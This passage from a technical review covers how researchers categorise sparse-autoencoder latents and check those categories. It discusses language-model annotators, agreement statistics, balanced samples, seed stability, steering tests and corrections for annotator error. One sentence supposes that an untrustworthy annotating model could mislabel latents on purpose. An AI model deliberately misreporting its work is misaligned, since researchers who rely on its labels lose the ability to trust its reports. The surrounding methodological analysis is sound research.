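Cao and colleagues compared their method with asking a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to group the latents. Each approach divided sets of 50 latents into five groups. For each group, a language model described half of the latents and then tried to pick out the other half from a mixture. Their method's groups scored 0.60 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.69 on GPT-2, while gpt-oss-120b's scored 0.58 and 0.65. The margins of error overlap slightly, so the advantage is modest. The difference in scale is clearer, because sets of 200 latents didn't fit into gpt-oss-120b's context window. Anyone using a language model to group thousands of labels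 would have to work in batches, which may produce different categories each time.

### An autoencoder with very few latents

Instead of sorting thousands of latents, researchers can train an autoencoder that has only as many latents as they want categories. Venhoff and colleagues built a taxonomy of the steps in models' reasoning this way. In outline, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the unit to classify, such as a sentence, and represent it by one activation vector, for example the average over its tokens.
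2. Train an autoencoder with perhaps 20 latents on many of these vectors.
3. Assign each sentence to the latent with the highest activation on it.
4. Read the sentences assigned to each latent and write a name for the category.

This method categorises texts, not the latents of an existing dictionary. Its advantage is that the rule for assigning a sentence doesn't depend on any label, so correcting a category's name doesn't change the assignments.

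However, training produces the categories that best reconstruct the activation vectors, and these may not be the ones that interest researchers. If much of the variation comes from formatting or the position of a sentence, some of the 20 latents will probably represent those features. A latent that covers a twentieth of all sentences is also likely to be polysemantic. The "therefore" latent would almost certainly not remain a separate category, and sentences containing the word would be spread across several others.

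Researchers still choose the number of latents. Having too few latents puts unrelated kinds of sentence in the same category, while having too many splits one kind of sentence across several categories. Training autoencoders of different sizes would show which categories persist.

### Level of detail, overlaps and leftovers

Broad categories are easier to assign consistently, but they can hide important differences between latents. Cao and colleagues tested their method on latents that respond to sums of two one-digit numbers. One such latent might fire only when the first number is 5. The category "arithmetic" would be correct for all of these latents but wouldn't show how they differ.

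Finer categories don't always add information. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo et al., 2026) classifies 15,934 research papers on language models using a taxonomy of 14 capabilities and 91 subskills based on cognitive science. Within ten of the 14 capabilities, a single subskill appeared in at least 90% of the papers, so the subdivisions separated few of those papers from one another. The same could happen with latents if nearly all those under "reasoning" also fell under a single subcategory.

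Dictionary size also affects the categories. For tool calls at layer 22, Chopra's Collateral category shrank from 17 of 40 latents in a dictionary of 16,384 to 6 of 50 in a dictionary of 262,144. Chopra suggests that larger dictionaries separate concepts more cleanly. Whatever the reason, category shares from dictionaries of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

Fang and colleagues' results also show how much a rule of one category per item can matter. They let papers have more than one category, and 3,388 counted as reasoning. Of these, 1,864 also counted as understanding the meaning of language. If each paper could have only one category, between 1,524 and 3,388 papers (10% to 21% of the total) would have counted as reasoning, depending on how the annotator assigned the overlapping papers, even with no disagreement about what any paper contains.

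They instruct annotators not to count engineering terms such as "memory", "attention" and "cache" as evidence of the mental capacities with the same names. This rule would suit latents too, because without it an annotator could file a latent for computer memory under the ability to remember.

Some latents will fit no category, and a forced choice hides them among the others. An "other" category keeps them visible but changes the percentages. If 100 of 1,000 latents concern reasoning and 200 fit nowhere, reasoning makes up 10% of all latents and 12.5% of the classified ones, so a report should state which figure it uses. The unclassified latents can also make up nearly the whole dictionary. Zierstek and colleagues started from a dictionary of 82,944 latents, and their six mechanisms don't show how the rest divide into categories.

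Cao and colleagues offer a more principled rule for latents on a boundary. It compares a latent's distance to the centre of its own group with its distance to the centre of the next nearest group. The assignment is safe if the error in estimating the latent's position is less than half the difference between these distances. For example, an error below 0.5 can't change the assignment if the distances are 2 and 3, but an error of 0.05 might if they are 2 and 2.1. They recommend leaving latents that don't meet this condition ungrouped or marking them as uncertain.

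## How are the categories checked?

The usual check is to have people sort a sample of the latents and count how often they choose the same category as the language model. Many taxonomies, including Chopra's, lack even this check. Researchers who measure agreement usually report it as Cohen's kappa, which is easy to misread because it depends on how common each category is in the sample.

### Agreement beyond chance

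Two annotators who assign categories at random will still agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of latents on which the annotators agree. The chance rate $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each annotator assigned categories at random but used each one as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It measures agreement on categories roughly as the intraclass correlation does for scores.

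Suppose two annotators agree on 86 of 100 latents. If there are five categories and both annotators put 20 latents in each, $p_e$ is 5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2, and kappa is 0.66/0.8, or about 0.83. Now suppose there are only two categories, and the annotators sort the latents like this:

| | Second annotator: reasoning | Second annotator: other |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: reasoning** | 13 | 7 |
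| **First annotator: other** | 7 | 73 |

They again agree on 86 latents, but $p_e$ is now 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, so kappa is only 0.18/0.32, or 0.56. The lower figure is fair because the second annotator agreed about only 13 of the 20 latents that the first filed under reasoning. Most of the 86% comes from latents that are clearly unrelated to reasoning.

Researchers often check the same number of latents from each category, because a random sample would contain too few from the rare ones. This is a good way to find unreliable categories, but the resulting kappa doesn't apply to the whole dictionary. Suppose a model puts 5% of latents under "reasoning" and the rest under "other", and a person agrees with 86% of its choices in each category. A sample with 100 latents from each category gives a kappa of 0.72. A random sample of the dictionary would give about 0.33, even though agreement within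 each category is still 86%.

### People checking GPT-4

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, used categories of latents to study which properties of language best predict activity in the brains of people listening to stories. They trained dictionaries on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B. For each latent, GPT-4 read the 20 tokens that activated it most, each with five tokens of context, and chose one of five types:

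- **Semantic:** the tokens share a meaning, such as words for emotions.
- **Syntactic:** they share a grammatical role, such as "who" and "which" introducing a clause.
- **Lexical:** they share a surface form, such as the ending "-ment".
- **Prediction:** the latent's activation tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token.
- **Other:** the tokens show no consistent pattern.

Two graduate students in computational linguistics then checked 500 latents per layer, 100 from each type. Guo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 and 14% disagreement. They also had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, relabel 200 latents, 40 from each type. The table gives the results for layer 24 of GPT-2 XL:

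| GPT-4's type | Share of all latents | People chose the same type | Kappa with people | Kappa with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 41% | 82% | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Syntactic | 22% | 86% | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Lexical | 11% | 84% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Prediction | 18% | 79% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Other | 8% | 62% | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The human figures don't match the headline numbers. Each type had 100 latents in the sample, so overall agreement is the average of the third column, 78.6%. Disagreement is therefore 21% instead of 14%, and kappa is (0.786 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.73, which is still respectable. The paper's text also reports that people moved 11% of GPT-4's semantic latents to another type, while its matrix of disagreements shows 18%. The more favourable figures may describe how often the two students agreed with each other, but Guo and colleagues also use 14% as the rate at which people disagreed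 with GPT-4.

Almost a third of the disagreements were between "prediction" and "other". This is unsurprising, because the formal test for a prediction latent is a correlation above 0.5 with a measure of the model's uncertainty, and the printed prompt doesn't give GPT-4 that correlation. The 0.5 threshold is also arbitrary. Prediction latents make up 24% of layer 24 at a threshold of 0.3 and 11% at 0.7.

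In this case the balanced sample does little harm. If the same error rates apply to the natural mix of types at layer 24, kappa comes to about 0.75, because no single type dominates. At layer 44, "prediction" and "other" together account for 60% of latents, and the same error rates would give about 0.69. (The checked sample can also be used to correct the shares themselves.)

Claude's overall kappa with GPT-4 was 0.84, so the two language models agreed with each other more than GPT-4 agreed with people. That would be expected if models share tendencies that people don't have. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that relabelling by a second model can't rule out a shared bias. A second model is therefore useful for finding unstable assignments, but its agreement is poor evidence that an assignment is right.

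They also tested the categories against brain data from eight listeners. They divided the semantic latents into five groups, such as concrete things, emotions and places, and used three earlier lines of neuroscience research to predict which of five brain regions each group would match. They predicted that ten of the 25 combinations of group and region would stand out. Seven combinations did, including six of the predicted ten, and a result this good would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence is modest because there were only eight listeners, but annotators' opinions could not have produced this result.

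A test like this evaluates groups of latents and can give a good result even when a fair number of individual latents are in the wrong category. The correlation between the predicted and observed patterns was 0.72, and it was still 0.58 when Guo and colleagues randomly changed a fifth of the labels.

### Agreement after seeing the model's answer

When annotators see a model's answer before giving their own, that answer may lead them to agree with each other. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) sorted latents from three open models into categories such as "positive behaviours", "causal reasoning" and "analytical framework". GPT-4o suggested categories for each latent, and two experts then made their own choices while viewing the activating texts and GPT-4o's suggestions. The experts agreed on 84.2% of latents,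 with a kappa of 0.79, and a third expert resolved the disagreements.

The same kappa would be much stronger evidence if the experts had not seen the suggestions. An expert who is unsure about a latent will tend to accept a plausible suggestion. If both do this, they will agree, even if neither would have thought of that category alone.

Suppose, for example, that both experts accepted GPT-4o's suggestion without review for half of the latents and agreed on 68.4% of the others. Their overall agreement would be 84.2%, as reported. The reported figures imply a chance agreement rate of about 25%, so the kappa for the latents they did judge would be only 0.58. Nothing suggests that the experts were this careless, but the published kappa doesn't rule it out.

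A third expert who sees only the latents on which the first two disagree can't catch a wrong suggestion that both accepted. Hiding the suggestions for a random part of the sample would show how much they influenced the experts.

A study by Mai and colleagues gives some reason to be suspicious of GPT-4o's suggestions here. They gave people and language models short stories about two events that might or might not be connected, and asked for a rating from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". People's average rating was 4.34, and GPT-4o's was 5.89. Categorising latents is a different task, but it also involves looking for a connection in a small amount of evidence.

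It isn't entirely clear whether the students in the brain study saw GPT-4's choices when they categorised the latents. Guo and colleagues write that the students "validated" the latents, which suggests that they did, but also write that the students categorised them independently.

### Agreement on finer categories

A taxonomy with several levels needs a separate check at each level. There is little evidence on this for latents, but *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested it on taxonomies of bug reports, source code and other software documents. Human researchers created some of the taxonomies, and two automated methods, TnT-LLM and CLIMB, generated the others.

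GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 each assigned every document to one of the most specific categories, without seeing each other's choices. Nakashima and colleagues measured agreement at each level with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but works for more than two annotators. The table compares the top level with the bottom one:

| Documents | Levels | Human-made | TnT-LLM | CLIMB |
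|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, errors of meaning | 2 | 0.56 → 0.57 | 0.49 → 0.44 | 0.37 → 0.35 |
| Generated code, errors of syntax | 2 | 0.41 → 0.43 | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.46 → 0.34 |
| Unreliable Dockerfiles | 2 | 0.76 → 0.56 | 0.78 → 0.70 | 0.72 → 0.55 |
| Quantum software discussions | 4 | 0.53 → 0.43 | 0.47 → 0.37 | 0.65 → 0.47 |
| Issues with fairness tools | 2 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.77 → 0.70 |
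| Common-sense bugs in mobile apps | 2 | 0.82 → 0.64 | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.72 → 0.65 |
| Bugs in C++ features | 2 | 0.73 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 0.57 → 0.47 |

Agreement fell for both automated methods on all seven sets of documents, and for the human-made taxonomies on five. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because annotators who agree on a subcategory must also agree on its parent, so the raw percentage can't be higher for subcategories. Alpha and kappa can still rise, because they correct for chance agreement, which is rarer when there are more categories. For example, two annotators who agree on 80% of items with four equally common categories have a kappa of 0.73. If they agree on 75% of items with 20 equally common subcategories, their kappa is 0.74.

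The type of document mattered at least as much as the level. The automated taxonomies did best on issues with fairness tools, where the wording often indicates the category directly, and much worse on generated code, where the annotators had to infer what had gone wrong. If the same is true of latents, categories for punctuation or programming languages will be much easier to apply consistently than categories for kinds of reasoning.

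Annotators also disagree when categories overlap. CLIMB's taxonomy included both "Network Dependency Failures" and "Remote Dependency Connection Flakiness", and the annotators split between them when labelling a Dockerfile that failed because of a connection timeout. Merging the two categories would have reduced the disagreement more than finding better annotators.

### Scoring a whole taxonomy

Agreement between annotators doesn't show whether a taxonomy has the right categories. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to test this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They applied their method of training very small autoencoders on whole sentences to nine "thinking" models, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

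They used about 430,000 sentences written in response to 12,102 exam questions. They represented each sentence by its average activation vector and allowed at most three latents to be active on it. For each model, they tried six layers and ten autoencoder sizes, from 5 to 50 latents. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a title and description for each latent after reading the 100 sentences that activated it most and 100 random ones from the same category.

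To choose among these 60 versions, they had GPT-4.1-mini produce three scores:

- **Consistency.** GPT-4.1-mini reads a category's description and decides which sentences in a mixed set belong to it. The score is the average F1 over all categories.
- **Completeness.** It rates how well each sentence fits its assigned category, from 0 to 10. A kind of sentence that the taxonomy has missed should fit badly wherever it ends up.
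- **Independence.** It rates how similar each pair of categories is. The score is the share of pairs rated as more different than alike. Ten categories make 45 pairs, so five overlapping pairs would give 40/45, or 0.89.

Venhoff and colleagues rescaled each score so that the worst version for a given model got 0 and the best got 1, then averaged the three scores. This average can rank versions for one model, but it doesn't show whether the best one is good. It kept rising as they added categories, so they chose taxonomies of 5 to 15 categories, where the improvement levelled off.

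The final taxonomy for ORZ-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, has problems that these scores can miss. Two of its categories are called "Performing Calculation Steps" and "Calculation Steps". Sentences in the first often announce an operation, as in "Now, perform the multiplication:", while those in the second carry it out. The distinction may be real, but the titles don't make it clear. Another category, "Issue Spotting", is about legal problems, so it depends on subject matter as well as the kind of reasoning.

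The description of "Conclusion Statements" lists "Therefore" and "Thus" as typical signals. GPT-4.1-mini is instructed to judge what a sentence does and ignore its topic, but these words make the answer easy to guess. So a high consistency score can't show whether the latent responds to conclusions or, like the invented "therefore" latent, to the words that usually introduce them.

Venhoff and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1-mini's grades with a person's. Agreement on the three scores, measured by kappa or correlation, was between 0.45 and 0.52. It reached 0.80 and 0.92 on well-defined categories, so most of the disagreement was about ambiguous ones. Grades this noisy are enough to rule out a bad taxonomy but are a weak basis for choosing between two similar ones.

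The check on the names was better designed. A person read the sentences for each of 15 ORZ-7B categories and wrote a title and description without seeing o4-mini's. The two versions matched exactly for eight categories and partly for six, and they disagreed for one. The main text reports this as 14 out of 15 matching, which is generous because it includes the six partial matches.

When the person and o4-mini labelled a category differently, the person tended to name the subject matter and o4-mini tended to name the mental operation. For one category, the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" and o4-mini wrote "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues consider o4-mini's version more useful because they want to classify reasoning. But o4-mini was told to name a "cognitive function", so it would probably have done so regardless of what the sentences had in common. Testing the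 category on sentences that apply formulas outside physics could show which label is more accurate.

### Would retraining give the same latents?

Venhoff and colleagues trained a 15-latent autoencoder for ORZ-7B five times with different random seeds to see whether the same latents would reappear. For every two runs, they paired the latents to maximize total similarity and counted a pair as matched if its cosine similarity was above 0.7. On average, 93.3% of latents matched (14 out of 15), ranging from 80% to 100% depending on which two runs were compared.

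For large dictionaries, they cite a figure of about 30% from Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). That paper found that overlap between seeds falls as the number of latents grows and as more of them are active at once, and rises with longer training. Dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty also overlapped more than TopK ones. Earlier studies found that dictionaries for GPT-2 shared over 90% of their latents, but those dictionaries were smaller and used ReLU. A high figure for only 15 latents fits this pattern.

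The gap between 93.3% and 30% may still be somewhat exaggerated, because there are several ways to count a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's approach, uses two. The looser one counts a latent if its decoder direction has a similarity above 0.7 with that of any latent in the other dictionary. The stricter one pairs latents once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counts a match only if the two pairings agree and both similarities exceed 0.7. Venhoff and colleagues describe only one pairing.

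The 0.7 threshold may also have been too easy to pass. It is demanding in ordinary dictionaries, where two unrelated directions have a similarity close to zero. But Venhoff and colleagues mention that different latents in the same small autoencoder often had similarities near 1. If that applies here, two latents for different kinds of sentence could count as a match. Publishing the similarities of the unpaired latents would show whether it does.

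A low match rate doesn't necessarily mean that a large dictionary's categories would change. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents tend to lie in subspaces that do reappear in each run, although the individual directions within them differ. Three perpendicular directions illustrate how this can happen. Let one run learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learn

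$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

Both sets cover the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so the match rate at a threshold of 0.7 would be zero. If the whole space concerned word endings, an annotator might well put all three latents under "lexical" in both runs.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions, while each unstable latent contributes little. Weighting latents by contribution instead of counting them equally would therefore make category sizes less dependent on the seed.

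There is a little direct evidence that totals vary less between training runs than individual latents do. Guo and colleagues trained their dictionaries with three seeds and report a standard deviation below 0.003 for all their metrics. But a claim that names particular latents, such as a list of the ten latents in a "deception" category, may apply to only one training run.

### Testing categories by steering

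Venhoff and colleagues' last check doesn't use anyone's opinion of the categories. Each thinking model has a base model from which it was trained. They tested whether the categories could be used to push the base model towards the thinking model's performance on mathematics problems:

1. Run the thinking model's written solutions through the base model, and find the tokens that the base model would not have predicted.
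2. At each of these tokens, record which latent of the small autoencoder is most active in the thinking model. This gives the category.
3. Train one steering vector per category, which is a direction to add to the base model's activation vectors so that it predicts the thinking model's next token. A small network sets the strength.
4. Let the base model solve new problems. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, add the vector for the category that is active in the thinking model.

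The result is the share of the gap in accuracy that steering closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{steered} - \text{base}}{\text{thinking} - \text{base}}$$

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ORZ-7B's base model scored 71.5%, the base model with steering 90.7%, and ORZ-7B itself 93.4%, so steering closed 88% of the gap. Averaged across three benchmarks, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the four models trained purely by reinforcement learning and about 11% for the other five, which had learned at least partly by imitating worked solutions.

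For two of the reinforcement-learning models, the researchers replaced the chosen category with a random one. The share of the gap that steering recovered fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. When they replaced the trained vectors with random directions, the steered model did worse than the base model. The categories therefore separate situations in which the base model needs different steering.

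This doesn't show that the category names are right, because the procedure doesn't use them. It also doesn't show that this taxonomy is better than another. Each vector was trained on a particular group of tokens, so applying the wrong one would probably do harm under any sensible grouping, including one based on surface wording. A stronger control would train new vectors on a rival grouping with the same number of categories and compare how much of the gap the two sets of vectors recover.

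A good average score for consistency, completeness and independence did not predict whether the categories would work in the steering test. Venhoff and colleagues describe the taxonomies for all nine models as similar in quality, yet steering worked well for only four. They attribute the difference to how the models were trained, though they allow that better steering vectors might narrow it.

The checks on ORZ-7B also don't all apply to the same taxonomy. The seed test used 15 latents from layer 16, and the person named 15 categories, but the steering test used a ten-category taxonomy from layer 20. That taxonomy is probably about as stable and as easy to name as the others, but nobody has tested this directly.

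## How do the annotating model's errors distort the result?

An annotator can put 94% of latents in the right category and still report 30% too many reasoning latents. Agreement figures show how often an annotator errs, but the effect on a taxonomy also depends on which latents the annotator mislabels. Language models tend to repeat the same kinds of mistake, so their errors don't cancel out over thousands of latents. Researchers have measured this mostly on texts such as tweets, essays and news articles, and much less on latents.

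### Which way the errors lean

A common worry is that language models describe what passages are about and overlook grammar or position. Some labels fit this, such as the one about people with authority for a latent that fired on "Stark", but the measured evidence is weaker. If GPT-4 strongly favoured meaning over form, we would expect more mistakes among the latents it called semantic than among the others. In the check by Guo and colleagues, people moved 11% of GPT-4's semantic latents to another type, while the overall rate of disagreement was 14%. (The paper's matrix of disagreements gives 18% and 21%, so the semantic rate is again lower.) The check can't show whether GPT-4 overlooks position, because none of the five types covers it.

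Models given the same definition can also draw a category too broadly or too narrowly. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three frontier models use one rubric to score the same work tasks for exposure to AI, and the models' average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, found a similar disagreement when models sorted US legislators' tweets into civil and uncivil. GPT-5.5-mini missed 47% of the uncivil tweets and 16% of the civil ones. Gemma 4 recognised more of the uncivil tweets but marked more civil ones as uncivil.

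Rewriting the prompt often doesn't correct a model's labelling errors. Researchers at Caltech reran a model's misclassified examples with improved prompts, which corrected only 34.8% of the mistakes. Mistakes the model had made with high confidence were especially hard to correct. An annotating model may therefore keep applying its own definition of "reasoning" even if the prompt gives a different one. Replacing the category's name with a neutral code, while keeping the definition, would show how much the name affects the labels.

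According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, the order of the categories is one of four prompt features that can change a model's answers. On average, though, prompt choices seem to matter little. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied what determines whether machine annotation leads to a wrong conclusion. Of the variation they could explain, 21% came from the task, 8% from the model's accuracy and less than 1% from the prompt. Annotating a sample of latents twice, with the categories shuffled the second time, would test a taxonomy for order effects with little extra annotation.

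Language models may also find a theme in examples that have none, as GPT-4o's high ratings in the story test by Mai and colleagues suggest. They may also miss patterns that exist. In Guo and colleagues' data, people moved 38% of the latents that GPT-4 had filed under "other" to a type with a recognisable pattern. Many of these were probably prediction latents, which GPT-4 had little chance of recognising from its prompt. A direct test for invented themes would mix passages from unrelated latents and count how often the annotator still names a theme.

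The evidence for shared errors is much stronger. For each pair of general-purpose models, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera looked at the tweets that at least one model had misclassified. On average, both models had misclassified 52% of these tweets. The figure was 63% for a set of articles that might convey political threats. Independent errors would have given 13% and 12%. On a third dataset, the two largest overlaps were between runs of the same model with different prompts. If one model writes the labels, scores them and assigns the categories, it will probably miss many of its own earlier mistakes.

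A majority vote among models doesn't correct the errors they share. In one study, all five general-purpose models misclassified the same 298 tweets, about a tenth of the total. RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model that the researchers had trained on human labels, classified 182 of them correctly.

Some of these shared errors, where several models differ from a human label, may be reasonable readings of ambiguous text. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) annotated texts from 14 political science studies themselves and compared their answers with those of 13 language models. Recent models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, and the models disagreed most on texts that also divided the researchers. One weakness is that the researchers wrote their instructions with help from GPT-5.5,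 which was also one of the annotators, although they got similar results on three studies with original instructions.

Ambiguity is unlikely to explain all of the errors. All five models missed 40% of the articles that human coders had marked as conveying a threat, and RoBERTa identified more than half of those. It was trained on the coders' labels, so it may have learned conventions that the other models had no access to.

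So far these errors are unintentional, but an untrustworthy annotating model could also mislabel latents on purpose.

### The size of one category

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 latents truly concern reasoning. The annotator recognises 85% of them and wrongly admits 5% of the rest:

| | Truly reasoning | Truly something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filed under reasoning** | 850 | 450 | 1,300 |
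| **Filed elsewhere** | 150 | 8,550 | 8,700 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The annotator labels about 94% of latents correctly and makes 600 mistakes. But of the 1,300 latents it labels as reasoning, 450 (35%) are not reasoning latents. There are nine times as many other latents as reasoning latents, so even a small error rate among them adds many wrong entries to the reasoning category.

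Let $\theta$ be the true share of latents in the category. The annotator's sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of those latents that it recognises, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of all other latents that it correctly leaves out. The share it reports is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Here that is 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.13. Solving for $\theta$ gives the standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and was meant for medical screening tests:

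$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1} = \frac{0.13 - 0.05}{0.85 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.10$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for studies in which a language model grades answers, and it works equally well for counting latents. The correction recovers the right total but can't identify which 450 latents were mislabelled, so a list of "reasoning latents" is as unreliable as before.

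With these error rates, the annotator overstates the size of any category that makes up less than 25% of the dictionary and understates the size of any larger one. The distortion is worst for rare categories. If only 1% of latents concerned reasoning, the annotator would report 5.8%, and 85% of the latents it labelled as reasoning would not belong there. A safety category in a general dictionary could easily be that rare.

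Researchers have to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from latents that people have checked, and small errors in these estimates can noticeably change the corrected share. If the annotator admits 5% of other latents but the estimate is 7%, the corrected share falls from 10% to 7.7%. If the estimate is 3%, it rises to 12.2%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include this uncertainty. Its researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 61/70 (0.871) and a specificity of 91/94 (0.968). The researchers then repeated these steps 10,000 times:

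1. Draw 82 papers at random from the 82 in the study, allowing repeats, and calculate the reported share of similar pairs.
2. Draw new values of the sensitivity and specificity, as if they had checked a different set of 70 similar and 94 dissimilar pairs.
3. Apply the correction.

The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the results. It accounts for the limited number of papers and checked pairs, but assumes that GPT-5.4 has the same error rates throughout the data.

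The correction fails if there are too few checked examples. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model judged whether recommended products were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of specificity was based on three items, and three of the four corrected shares were negative.

### Comparing two models

Many studies compare category sizes between models, layers or stages of training. If the annotator has the same error rates for both models, the correction's denominator shows what happens to a difference:

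$$p_B - p_A = (q_1 + q_0 - 1)(\theta_B - \theta_A)$$

A true gap of 10 percentage points therefore shrinks to 8 with the error rates above. If the error rates differ, the gap can grow or reverse. The table assumes that reasoning latents make up 10% of model A's dictionary and 20% of model B's:

| Annotator's performance on model B | Reported for A | Reported for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on A | 13% | 21% | 8 points |
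| Wrongly admits 10% instead of 5% | 13% | 25% | 12 points |
| Recognises 55% instead of 85%, wrongly admits 1% instead of 5% | 13% | 11.8% | −1.2 points |

The annotator's error rates may differ between the models being compared. Bai and colleagues, for example, trained a separate dictionary for each version of Qwen3-4B. If one dictionary had vaguer labels, the annotator might assign more of its latents to "reasoning" by mistake. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) points out that the standard correction also assumes equal error rates when researchers use it to compare groups. Checking the annotator on the pooled latents can miss the problem. If the annotator overstates a category by two points for one model and understates it by two points for the other, its average error is zero, but the gap between the models is off by four points.

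Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a drug trial to show that the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. Invented annotators read patients' records for side effects, and the true effect of the drug was 1.0 on the scale of the analysis:

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more side effects among treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
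| Misses more side effects among untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the best estimate. A taxonomy would have the same problem if, for example, the annotator missed more reasoning latents in early layers than in late ones.

Correcting both groups with one set of error rates can make the comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test on biology questions in which Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large judged the answers, and its raw judgements put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The standard correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for Qwen's answers but only 1.09 for Gemma's, and a sum of 1 means that the verdicts carry no information. The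 correction divides by this sum minus 1, and dividing by a number as small as 0.09 greatly magnifies any error.

Estimating the error rates separately for the two models avoided a confident wrong answer, but the interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to show which model was ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting the sum of sensitivity and specificity for each model before trusting any corrected comparison.

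### More than two categories

With several categories, what matters is which ones the annotator confuses. A confusion matrix $M$ records this. In the form that *Multi-Label Quantification* (2022) uses, its entry $m_{ij}$ is the probability that the annotator assigns category $i$ to an item that truly belongs to category $j$. If $\theta$ is now the list of true shares and $p$ the list of reported ones, then

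$$p = M\theta \quad\text{and so}\quad \hat\theta = M^{-1}p$$

For example, suppose the true shares are 10% reasoning, 30% code and 60% other:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.14\\0.28\\0.58\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.80&0.10&0.05\\0.10&0.80&0.05\\0.10&0.10&0.90\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.10\\0.30\\0.60\end{pmatrix}$$

The annotator reports 14% reasoning, 28% code and 58% other, and multiplying these by the inverse matrix recovers the true shares. In practice, the matrix is hard to estimate. Seven categories, as in Chopra's taxonomy, involve 42 separate error rates, and a random sample contains few latents from the rare categories. If the annotator can hardly tell two categories apart, small errors in the matrix cause large errors in the result. Corrected shares can fall below 0 or above 1. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) lists several remedies, such as clipping and rescaling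 the shares or searching only among valid shares.

A simpler method is available if researchers choose the latents to check by assigned category, for instance 200 at random from each. They can then estimate $r_{ij}$, the share of latents assigned to category $i$ that truly belong to category $j$, and weight it by the size of each assigned category:

$$\hat\theta_j = \sum_i p_i\, r_{ij}$$

In the example with 10,000 latents, about 131 of 200 latents checked from the "reasoning" category would be correctly labelled, and about three of 200 checked from the rest would concern reasoning. The corrected share is 0.13 × 131/200 + 0.87 × 3/200, or 9.8%. This method needs no matrix inversion, and its results are always valid shares.

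Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the latents that the model assigned to categories other than reasoning. If the check had found six missed reasoning latents instead of three, the estimate would have been 11.1%. It therefore makes sense to check extra latents from the largest categories, even if they look uninteresting.

Researchers can't calculate sensitivity and specificity directly from such a sample, because it contains far too many latents filed under reasoning. They would first have to weight the counts to match the whole dictionary. Among these 400 latents, the annotator recognised 131 of 134 reasoning latents and correctly left out 197 of 266 others. Without weighting, these counts suggest a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 74%, when the true values are 85% and 95%. The standard correction would then give a share of −18%.

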